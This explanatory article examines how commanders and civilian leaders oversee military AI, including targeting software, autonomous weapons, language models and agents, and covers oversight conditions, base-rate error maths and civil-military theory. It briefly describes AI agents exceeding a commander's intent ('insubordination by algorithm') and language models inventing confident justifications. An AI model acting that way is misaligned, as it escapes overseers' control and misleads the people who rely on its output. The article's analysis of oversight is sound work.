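# How Commanders and Civilian Leaders Oversee Military AI

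## Which military AI systems need oversight, and who oversees them?

Military AI is software that armed forces use to recognise objects in images, sort intelligence, draft documents, plan operations and guide weapons. Engineers build much of it by training a model on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand, which makes its failures harder to predict. Informed oversight is supervision by people who understand such a system well enough to judge its use and have the power to change or stop it. In most states, these people form a chain from the system's operator to the head of government, while a legislature and its auditors provide oversight from outside that chain.

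Military AI includes many different systems, and no one can supervise them as a single thing. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys the systems that armed forces use or may soon use and argues that an objection to one type often does not apply to another. For oversight, it is useful to sort these systems by what a supervisor sees and what the supervisor still has to decide.

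### Four kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It does not have to use AI, and some analysts count landmines as autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The same article describes the V2U, a Russian drone that reportedly uses AI to pick and strike targets where jamming has cut the radio link. It is uncertain how autonomous the V2U is. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande say that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest.

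The person who launches such a weapon decides in general terms what type of target it may attack, in what area, and for how long. The weapon then applies that decision to a particular object. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) calls the resulting risk direct, because a false identification can lead straight to an attack.

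A decision-support system gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Such tools date from the 1970s. They can describe what is on the battlefield, forecast what an enemy may do, or propose an action, such as by listing possible targets. The supervisor sees information that software has already filtered and decides, item by item, whether to act on it. Blanchard and Bruun note that harm from these systems is indirect, since someone must first accept a wrong output and then act on it. Requiring a person's decision is a safeguard only if that person can challenge the output.

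Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, do staff work such as writing summaries, briefings and first drafts. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models, opened in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior official put its users at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel, with about half a million using such tools almost daily. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure. The same official told the conference Harper covered that the models would spread to secret and top-secret networks. A supervisor of this kind of AI sees a finished text rather than a target on a screen, decides whether to sign it or send it on, and may not realize that a machine wrote any of it. *Pentagon officials boast of using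 AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that officials have also used the tools to write reports to Congress, which oversees the department.

A software agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that uses other software to work through a series of steps towards a goal. Pentagon staff had built 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil by the spring of 2026. Most are presumably office helpers, but the military also has more ambitious plans for agents. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (DefenseScoop, 2026) describes an Army task force's plan for a network-defence team made up entirely of agents. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents Biddle obtained that show the military trying to deploy agents that would hack its adversaries. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*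 (Tucker, 2026) covers another agent that would serve commanders directly.

Whoever supervises an AI agent sees its goal, its result and perhaps a log of the steps between. The most important decision comes earlier, when someone chooses which accounts, networks and tools the agent may use. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, worry that agents will do something nobody programmed or foresaw and so exceed what the commander intended. They call this "insubordination by algorithm", and they want software to assist commanders without becoming the main actor.

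Some systems can move between these kinds. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which a person must order each engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself. Switching modes turns it from something close to decision support into an autonomous weapon. Citing cases where software directs many weapons at once, Bondar and Mande argue that software that selects the targets is itself the weapon, and that the rules for autonomous weapons should cover it. Their argument is sound for software that can order strikes by itself. But if a person still orders each strike, the software does not meet the Pentagon's test of an autonomous weapon, and it needs different safeguards. Limits on area and duration suit a weapon that acts alone, while a recommendation tool needs a user who has the time and information to reject its advice.

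### One target, from sensor to strike

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: setting the commander's objectives, developing targets, analyzing which weapons are suitable, obtaining the commander's decision, attacking, and assessing the result. It also provides a faster sequence for unplanned targets.

Suppose a drone films a mobile missile launcher on a desert road, and the staff are using Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, which the company Palantir supplies. On the account in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on public demonstrations, interviews and company documents, the launcher's path would run roughly like this:

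1. A person, the commander, sets objectives and with them the kinds of target the staff should look for.
2. Software combines the drone's video with other feeds. The version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
3. Software finds the launcher. A computer-vision model marks it with a yellow box on an analyst's screen.
4. A person, the analyst, checks the label and confirms or rejects it.
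5. Software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, using time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. A person chooses the weapon and orders the strike, under authority that comes from the commander. A military lawyer may advise.
7. Software on the weapon may guide it over the last stretch. Sensors then send back images, and people, often with more software, judge whether the attack worked.

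People make every formal choice on this path, but from the fourth step onward they choose among options that software presents. An analyst who confirms the yellow box may never look at the vehicle beside it that the model missed. With language models, users can now also question the system in plain English and ask it for courses of action.

Armed forces have good reasons to want targeting software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a celebrated cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its figures measure pace and staffing, not error rates. Software has not made every crew smaller.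 Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a single small drone strike in Ukraine, including a commander who decides whether to engage.

If the staff sent an autonomous weapon to hunt for launchers instead, the weapon would carry out steps three to six. People would have chosen the area and the type of target, but no analyst would have looked at this particular launcher before the weapon struck it.

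### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and campaigners usually describe the human role in an attack in terms of a "loop", meaning a decision cycle. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, gave the common definitions in 2012. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon attacks a target only after a human command. With a person *on the loop*, the system selects and attacks a target while an operator watches and can override it. With people *out of the loop*, the system selects and attacks a target without any human input. These definitions roughly match the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons.

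Militaries can deliberately move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" to gain speed. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then in charge of North American air defence, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the armed forces needed a human on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance", with machines doing what machines can do and people keeping the key moral decisions. If a person must approve every shot against incoming rockets, the shots may come too late.

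The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe oversight poorly because their meaning depends on where the speaker draws the loop. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires, and the missile then searches a volume of sky with its own radar and steers itself to the target. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. The label can also change while the hardware stays the same. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

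Labels such as "in the loop" are least useful for judging how well the human understands the decision. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an Army lawyer's case for dropping the term, gives the example of C-RAM, a gun that detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon to proceed. On paper, "in the loop" describes that operator, an analyst who spends an hour on the evidence and knows where the model tends to fail, and somebody who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on. DiNapoli cites three law professors, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who listed nine jobs that a human in the loop may do, from correcting errors to serving as a "warm body" whose presence preserves a human post.

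DiNapoli probably goes too far in wanting to discard the vocabulary. Supervisors need to know whether an attack can happen without a further human act, and they can still use the vocabulary to describe that. But it doesn't justify the reassurance that officials use it to give. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), Pentagon officials regularly tell audiences that policy guarantees a human in the loop, but it never has. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", while many other states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control".

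### Who supervises what

The chain of command is the line of people through whom authority over military action passes. In the United States, orders for operations go from the president to the defence secretary, then to the commander of a regional or specialised headquarters, then through subordinate commanders to the operator. Military lawyers advise people in this chain, while legislators and auditors are outside it.

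| Overseer | What they supervise | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or analyst | A single detection, recommendation or engagement | Reject a label, hold fire, abort where the system allows it |
| Commander | The attacks and systems under their command | Set limits, approve or refuse strikes, stop using a system |
| Military lawyer | The legality of planned attacks and of new weapons | Advise; the commander normally decides |
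| Defence minister and officials | Policy, testing and purchases | Issue directives, restructure or cancel programmes |
| Head of government | National policy and the use of force | Order or forbid operations, appoint and dismiss |
| Legislature | Law, money and the conduct of the executive | Fund or refuse, demand reports, hold hearings |
| Auditors and inspectors | Whether programmes deliver what officials promised | Examine records and report findings, without power to command |

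Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide whether and for what ends a state uses force, while officers advise them and carry out their lawful orders. It is meant to keep the military answerable to voters. The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief and gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise and fund armed forces. Civilian leaders rarely approve individual strikes. They work through rules, appointments and budgets, so they depend heavily on what subordinates tell them about how an AI system behaves.

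Civilian control can also shift from Congress to the executive branch. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, to bring the armed forces' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. His staff plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and a new command of this rank needs authorisation from Congress. Yet *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials in charge wrote that, without legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth would maintain civilian control either way, but Congress would have less say if he delegated those authorities.

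Supervision also differs in scale, as Maven shows. For a single decision, an analyst and a commander judge, sometimes within minutes, whether a yellow box marks a launcher and whether to strike it. Supervising the system means checking whether the model labels launchers reliably in bad weather or under camouflage, and whether it still does so after an update. That takes testers, lawyers and officials who can see results from many cases. Supervising the programme means deciding whether the armed forces should build their operations around such software at all, at what cost and under whose management. Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg made such decisions in March 2026, when he made Maven a permanent budget programme and placed it under the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Hegseth made a similar decision for drones when he [created a single manager for unmanned systems](Williams (2026),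 in *Under new management*).

*(Correction: the last sentence above contains a stray link. It should read: Hegseth did likewise for drones when he ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems, as Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported.)*

Congress and its auditors mostly oversee military AI at the programme level. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the wider effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services still lacked a guiding framework and concrete goals for measuring progress.

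Careful oversight at one scale does not make up for neglect at another. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's first investigation blamed the crew for complacency and poor knowledge of their equipment. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The system was ordinary automation, not AI, but the sailors on watch were supervising a single manoeuvre, using a flawed design that other people had approved long before.

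## What makes oversight informed rather than merely formal?

A supervisor can have authority over a system without understanding it, as the crew of the *John S. McCain* did. Oversight is merely formal when a supervisor holds the post and signs the record but could not realistically have prevented a mistake. Formal and informed oversight look the same on paper, so telling them apart requires asking what the supervisor was able to know and do.

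### Four conditions for one supervisor

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed a test for high-risk AI in general. The group, which includes computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and asks what a person needs in order to do that. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

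- *Power to intervene.* The supervisor can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Knowledge.* The supervisor understands the situation well enough, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do.
- *Command of oneself.* The supervisor can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job too dull for anyone to keep paying attention.
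- *Fitting intentions.* The supervisor wants to do the job properly, which means reducing risk while giving due weight to the other interests at stake.

These conditions come in degrees. A supervisor may know enough for the task despite not knowing many things about the system. The researchers deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague because the power and knowledge a supervisor needs vary by system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while staff using a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking.

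Sterz and colleagues also argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, an army cannot make an officer morally responsible for a strike just by having the officer sign for it. The officer must also have been able to recognise a bad strike and stop it. They caution that legal definitions of responsibility vary and may not match theirs.

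### An officer approves a strike

Suppose that software flags a warehouse as a store for attack drones, and a major has 90 seconds to approve or reject a strike on it. This example is partly based on a scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion. In that scenario, an ally's model gives a target a confidence score of 0.94, and the commander has never met the allied officers who spent sixteen hours building the intelligence behind it.

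A major reviewing a strike nominated by an AI model is in a good position to oversee it. She can stop the strike by pressing "reject". She knows that the model sometimes mistakes farm machinery for launch equipment and that the newest image is two hours old. She also knows that a surveillance drone could take another look, at the risk of losing the target. She is four hours into her shift, and she wants to destroy the targeted drones without killing uninvolved people. Her approval is a meaningful check because she would probably have rejected a bad nomination.

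The major might instead lack the power to stop the attack. If the pilot already has orders to attack unless someone countermands them, and a message from the major takes two minutes to arrive, she may spot an error in the first ten seconds and still be too late to stop the bomb. Sterz and colleagues call an option like hers a "pseudo-option" and compare it to a stop button that doesn't work. A merely unattractive option is different. If rejecting the target would only mean an awkward conversation with a general, the major still has the power to do it, though she may need some courage.

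A major may have the power to stop a strike but not know enough to use it well. She sees a score of "0.94" but does not know whether it means that the building is probably a warehouse or that the warehouse probably holds drones. Nor does she know how often the model has been right at that score. She is also unsure whether pressing "hold" keeps the target under watch, which would be a sensible precaution, or passes it to another team that will strike in ten minutes, which would protect nobody. She cannot tell good nominations from bad ones, so she will approve both. The Cove suggests that before any such strike, a legal adviser should ask whether the unit can identify the target as lawful on evidence it holds independently of the AI, a question this major could not answer.

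A supervisor who has the power and the knowledge to intervene may still be too tired to weigh the evidence, for example if she is in the nineteenth hour of her shift and the warehouse on her screen is her hundredth target nomination. Sterz and colleagues hold that a supervisor can act quickly and still be in control of herself, as when she hits a stop button by reflex to save a worker from a robot. Tedium can do as much damage as tiredness. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and no lives were at stake, but they suggest that attention and motivation depend on how an organisation designs the job as well as on who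 does it.

Finally, a major who is rested, knowledgeable and able to reject a strike may still approve it without scrutiny. Her superiors may rank targeting teams by the number of targets they clear, or require her to write a report when she overrules the software but not when she agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues warn that such a reporting rule can discourage people from overruling. They also describe conflicts of role, such as that of a hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and check the fairness of the tool that ranks them. Targeting often has this conflict, since the officer who wants the target destroyed may also be the one who checks the nomination. Avoiding all risk would not be a fitting intention either, because an officer who rejects every nomination applies no more scrutiny than one who approves them all.

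In each of these cases the log shows the same name, time and approval. An investigator with only the log could not tell the cases apart, yet they need different fixes: a faster link to the pilot, better information, shorter shifts, or a change in what the command rewards. A second signature is a common remedy, but it helps only if the second officer has what the first lacked. Experiments on human reviewers have produced mixed results, so even a well-placed officer may miss an error.

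### From one supervisor to an organisation

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the four conditions, and two of its authors, Markus Langer and Kevin Baum, also worked on the 2024 paper. But it defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm from a system less likely or less severe. A supervisor who meets the four conditions is well placed to prevent harm but may not prevent it.

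Results are the better measure when someone can establish the truth about each target, as on a test range. This is much harder in war. Nobody may ever learn who was inside the warehouse, and if the major rejects the strike, nobody can observe what it would have done. An inspector can check the four conditions before anyone is hurt, so they remain useful even to an army that accepts the newer definition.

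The researchers behind the 2026 framework also turn its conditions into practical questions. For monitoring, they ask whether the right information is available, whether the supervisor can notice it, and whether she interprets it correctly. If engineers changed the major's model last week and its scores are no longer reliable, the warning might exist only in the engineers' notes. It might be in a corner of her screen where she overlooks it, or she might read it without understanding that 0.94 no longer means what it did. A better screen would help only if she is overlooking the warning. For intervention, the researchers ask whether the supervisor can act and whether a suitable action is feasible at that moment. They count authority, skill and willingness as parts of being able to act.

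Their largest change is to spread oversight across an organisation. They want people who watch single outputs in real time, specialists who study patterns across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system, and officials who enforce rules and contracts. This makes the major's job more reasonable, because she does not have to discover in 90 seconds that the model's accuracy has slipped, as long as somebody else is tracking it and can withdraw the model.

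When several people share the work of oversight, each may assume that another is checking. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. Their other test cases were air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, so they have not yet shown that the framework suits a military system that an enemy is trying to deceive. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

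### Civilians, officers and contractors

A defence minister who cannot see the work firsthand depends on what subordinates know and want. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, built a theory of civil-military relations around this dependence in *Armed Servants* (2003), using the principal-agent model from economics. In this model, a principal, such as a shop owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, to do work that the owner cannot do alone. The manager knows more about the daily business than the owner and may have different aims.

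In Feaver's account, civilian leaders are the principal and the armed forces are the agent. Civilians delegate to officers because officers know more about fighting, and then choose how closely to monitor them. They can set a broad goal and wait for results, or impose detailed rules, send inspectors and reserve some decisions for themselves. Closer monitoring takes civilians' time, slows operations and can waste the expertise that led them to delegate.

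Officers also choose between what Feaver calls "working", which is doing the job as the civilians want it done, and "shirking". Shirking need not involve laziness. A general who stays up all night inflating the estimated cost of an operation to talk a president out of it is shirking. Officers have more reason to shirk when they disagree more strongly with the civilians, when the civilians are less likely to find out, and when the expected punishment is lighter.

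Feaver argued that American civilians had monitored their forces closely throughout the Cold War, and that obedience depended partly on what officers expected to happen if they resisted. He was disputing Samuel Huntington's claim in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that civilians should give officers wide autonomy within their profession, and that professional officers would then stay obedient and out of politics. Feaver also defended civilians' "right to be wrong". Officers may argue against a foolish order, but they should carry it out if it is lawful, because voters gave the decision to elected civilians.

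The four conditions have counterparts in civilian oversight of the military. Monitoring gives civilians knowledge, and their ability to punish officers or withdraw authority gives them power. Disagreement between civilians and officers concerns intentions. AI puts the most strain on knowledge, because it adds links to the chain of delegation. A commander who uses a targeting system relies on the office that bought it. That office relies on an integrator, the company that assembled the software, and the integrator may rely on another company for the underlying model. At each link, whoever delegates the work tends to know less about it than whoever does it, so an officer may know more about the system than the minister but less than the contractor.

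In Feaver's account, civilians worry mainly about officers who conceal what they know or act on it against civilian wishes. With AI, an officer can assure a minister in good faith that a system is reliable and be wrong, because the contractor did not pass on a test result or because nobody ran the test. Questioning the officer more closely or punishing her afterwards won't produce knowledge she never had. The minister needs another source of information, such as testers who can examine the system directly or a contract that obliges the company to disclose failures.

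AI can also make monitoring easier. If software records every recommendation and every human response, a minister's staff can review thousands of decisions that would once have left little trace. That would help civilians spot a targeting team that approves every recommendation, but it would also tempt them to interfere in decisions they delegated for good reason.

President Trump addressed the dependence on contractors in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. To improve the government's knowledge of AI, he also ordered standard testing methods and a training curriculum on what current AI can and cannot do.

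The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment of the memorandum by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, noted that the document places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This keeps authority with people who answer to an elected president, but it also leaves the chain of command largely to check itself. Civilian leaders who hear only from the military are in a weak position to oversee it, which is why Feaver counted the press among their sources of information.

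### Judgment or control?

Civilian leaders can also decide in advance how much human involvement they expect in the use of force. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed forces to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets out some of what that judgment requires. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions off. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training, and must teach commanders the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. These rules cover knowledge and the power to intervene, but they barely address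 fatigue or incentives.

They also apply only to weapon systems, so they probably don't cover a separate program that merely recommends targets, like the major's. Under the Pentagon's broader 2020 ethical principles for AI, personnel should use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with any AI capability.

Supporters of "meaningful human control" want more than the 2023 American directive requires. Human Rights Watch, in its review of the directive, argued that "control" is the better word because it covers both the mental act of judging and the physical act of preventing harm. The group wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and to require such control over all other autonomous weapons. The directive contains neither ban. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office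 in 2023 and later co-wrote the assessment of Trump's memorandum, told reporters that the directive sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

According to The Cove, 42 states advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement at international talks in September 2025. Australia was not among them and has co-sponsored working papers with the United States and Britain. But the two camps overlap. NATO's principles resemble the American wording, and British policy uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control".

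Human Rights Watch objects that the Pentagon has never made clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who determines it. The directive's glossary defines "operator", "fielding" and "failure" but not the policy's central phrase. The rival standard, "control", is open to much the same objection. A Pentagon official explained that the 2023 edition dropped some uses of the word partly because people kept asking what it meant and how it differed from "judgment". Just Security finds the two standards equally ambiguous.

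The United States replies that no fixed rule could suit every weapon. Just Security describes a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Requiring a careful human review of every shot would make the C-RAM gun useless, because it has seconds to fire. A brief check suits the gun, since the rockets it aims at carry nobody. The same check would be reckless for a drone hunting fighters in a town, which may have minutes to fire and whose mistakes can kill families.

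Supporters of meaningful human control can accept most of this, since what counts as "meaningful" can also vary. The disagreement is over whether some weapons should be prohibited no matter how well their crews understand them, and whether each state may decide that for itself.

The flexible standard is defensible, and Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of their own definition in the same way. But someone still has to decide what the standard means for each weapon. Courts do this for "reasonable care" in public rulings, while the Pentagon does it mostly out of public view. When campaigners asked in 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the directive's senior review, an official said he could not comment on individual systems. Who decides is therefore a more serious question than the missing definition. For the major's software, either phrase would become usable if a named official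 wrote down how long a review must take, what evidence the reviewer must see, and how late she can still stop the strike.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee tried to define the American phrase in June 2026. That month, Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year.

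## What must a commander know about an AI system before relying on it?

A major with 90 seconds to approve a strike has no time to learn how her software behaves. Her commander has to find out beforehand, when deciding whether the unit should use the system and for which tasks. *AI for Military Decision Making* (Probasco et al., April 2025), published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, offers a framework for that decision. It tells commanders to ask about a system's scope, its data, and how people and software work together. Under those headings, a commander needs to know where the system works, what data it uses, how often it makes each kind of error, what its confidence scores mean, how it fails, and which version is running.

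### Where the system works and what it learned from

A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which testers have shown that it works. The commander should ask where and against what they tested it, and how those conditions differ from the ones the unit will face. A good answer is a written list of the terrain, weather, sensors and target types tested, with the number of trials for each, plus the conditions that nobody has tested.

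According to CSET, a model trained to map flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Orenburg in Russia or Liers in Germany, where the landscape looks different. Models can also fail when people change their behaviour, as happened in 2020 when the pandemic disrupted models that had predicted shopping and traffic well. A launcher detector tested in the desert could face both problems if the army moved to a forest and the enemy began parking launchers in barns.

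The envelope also covers tasks and users. A tool that finds a sniper's blind spots in an image has an obvious purpose and obvious limits, but a chatbot does not. The CSET paper raises concerns about products sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to drones. Operators are likely to use such a tool for jobs that nobody has validated. Even a narrow tool can be safe for one user and unsafe for another. A trained intelligence officer may notice that a machine-written summary has left out an important sign, while a general who has not followed the underlying reports may not.

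The commander should ask what data the model was trained on, what data it is receiving now, and how old both are. A recently trained model may still be working from a two-hour-old image, as the major's was. A good answer also covers the known gaps in the data. A single busy sensor can send so many reports from one area that people and software rely on it too much, and some enemies are better than others at hiding or at planting false information.

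Developers sometimes fill gaps in their data with simulations. This can work well for missiles and tanks, because engineers understand the physics and can check the simulation against real trials. It is much less reliable for political behaviour. Uprisings are also hard to predict because history offers a few hundred examples at most, however many social media posts a model processes. The CSET paper describes traditional intelligence analysis as more valuable in such cases.

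### How often the system is wrong

A commander needs to know how often a detector misses real targets and how often it raises an alert over something else, because a claim that it is "95% accurate" may not distinguish the two errors. The commander also needs the base rate, the share of objects in the search area that are targets. The manufacturer cannot supply the base rate because it depends on where the unit is looking, so the unit's own intelligence staff have to estimate it.

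Suppose a detector finds 95% of real targets and correctly clears 95% of other objects. Testers try it on 10,000 objects, half of them targets. It raises 4,750 correct alerts and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alerts are correct. The army then sends it to a valley where only 100 of 10,000 objects are targets. It finds 95 of them, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 other objects, raising 495 false alerts. Only 95 of its 590 alerts, or about 16%, are correct.

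The detector is as good as it was in the test. There are simply far more harmless objects for it to get wrong. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

| Targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
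| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 500 | 2% |

The commander should treat an alert in this valley as a reason to look again, because a unit that struck on alerts alone would hit the wrong object about five times in six. The detector is still useful because it has narrowed 10,000 objects to 590 while missing only five targets, and an object it doesn't flag is almost certainly harmless.

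If an analyst needs three minutes to recheck each alert, 590 alerts take almost 30 hours of work. A commander who does not have those hours can use other intelligence to search only the most likely part of the valley, which raises the base rate. A second sensor can also help. If it had the same error rates and checked all 590 alerts, it would keep about 90 real targets and 25 false alarms, so 78% of the remaining alerts would be right. This works only if the two sensors make different mistakes. Two cameras that both mistake a farm trailer for a launcher are little better than one. For 95% of alerts in the valley to be right through better software alone, developers would have to cut the false alarms from 495 to 5.

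Many detectors let users trade false alerts against missed targets. A stricter setting produces fewer false alerts but misses more targets, which may suit a strike in a town but be disastrous for missile defence. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs a research department at the US Army War College, proposes in *Fighting with Data* (2026) that staffs track both errors with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found). A commander should ask for precision and recall separately, because the same F1 score can describe very different detectors. One with 90% precision and 60% recall scores the same as one with 60% precision and 90% recall, but four in ten of the second detector's alerts are wrong.

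The commander also needs to know how well the staff do the job without the software. People misread images too, and waiting can be risky. The CSET paper cites General Colin Powell's rule of thumb that a commander needs at least 40% of the relevant information to decide, but that waiting for more than 70% may make the decision too late. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's claim in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours, or even days, into seconds. A tool with a known and tolerable error rate may be better than a careful method that finds the launcher after it has fired.

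### What a confidence score means

The commander should ask what share of past detections with a given score were correct, and where those detections were made. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 94% of detections scored 0.94 are correct. A good answer is a table that compares past scores with confirmed results under conditions like the present ones. Without such a table, a score of 0.94 may be useful only for ranking one detection above another.

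The score's accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of objects that are targets. Suppose testers calibrated the score on a set in which half the objects were targets. In the valley, where one object in a hundred is a target, a detection scored 0.94 would be right only about 14% of the time, even if launchers and trucks looked exactly as they had in the test. Someone has to recalibrate the score for the valley, or at least warn the analysts.

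Language models often give no confidence score, and readers may mistake a confident tone for one. The CSET paper warns that these models can state falsehoods confidently and invent justifications that fit what the user expects. It cites research which found that such explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, but a fluent explanation still can't replace a measured error rate. It is better for a staff officer to ask for the original reports and read them.

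### How it fails, and which version is running

A commander should ask what the unit will see when the system stops working, because some failures are harder to notice than a video feed going black. If software stops marking launchers, an analyst may not notice, because a road with an unmarked launcher on it can look empty. A good answer describes the signs of failure, an automatic warning, and a fallback that the unit has rehearsed. Pfaff notes that statistical tools can measure how often a model's inputs fall outside its training data, which might alert a unit after it moves from desert to forest.

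Such a warning may miss an enemy's deception, because a good decoy produces the kind of image the model learned to recognise. The commander also needs results from trials in which people tried to fool the system with decoys, camouflage or false data. If nobody has run such trials, the unit should assume that the enemy will try these methods.

Commanders should be able to withdraw an AI system as easily as they introduced it. The CSET paper recommends that commanders set the time, place and circumstances in which a unit may use a system, and end or adjust that use when conditions change. It compares this with the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire by itself. Crews enable automatic firing only under strict conditions and follow a well-known protocol.

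A commander needs to know which version of a system the unit is using, because test results apply only to the version tested. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini, on August 31, 2026. An officer who says that "the AI on the portal" checked a plan therefore hasn't identified the system. The commander needs the product, the version, the date of the last change, and whether anyone has repeated the tests since, along with the name of the person who will tell the unit about the next update. A White House rule requires the government to approve material changes, but that won't help a battalion unless someone tells it about them.

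### When nobody can check the answer

Error rates are useful for judging a detector because an analyst can usually look at the vehicle and find out what it is. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff 2026) argues that they are much less useful for judging a plan or a forecast. A plan that failed may have been the best one available, and one that succeeded may have rested on a coincidence. Pfaff borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct one. A launcher's current location is a puzzle, but an enemy general's intent may be a mystery, and more data may not resolve it. The CSET paper makes a similar point with the example of a coin. Thousands of tosses can establish that the odds are even, but nobody can use them to predict how the next toss will land.

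For such questions, Pfaff wants commanders to judge "fit", meaning how well the people, software and procedures work together in a particular environment. He divides fit into three parts: whether the system presents the relevant facts in a form the staff can use, whether people and software together produce plausible explanations, and whether they revise those explanations when events contradict them.

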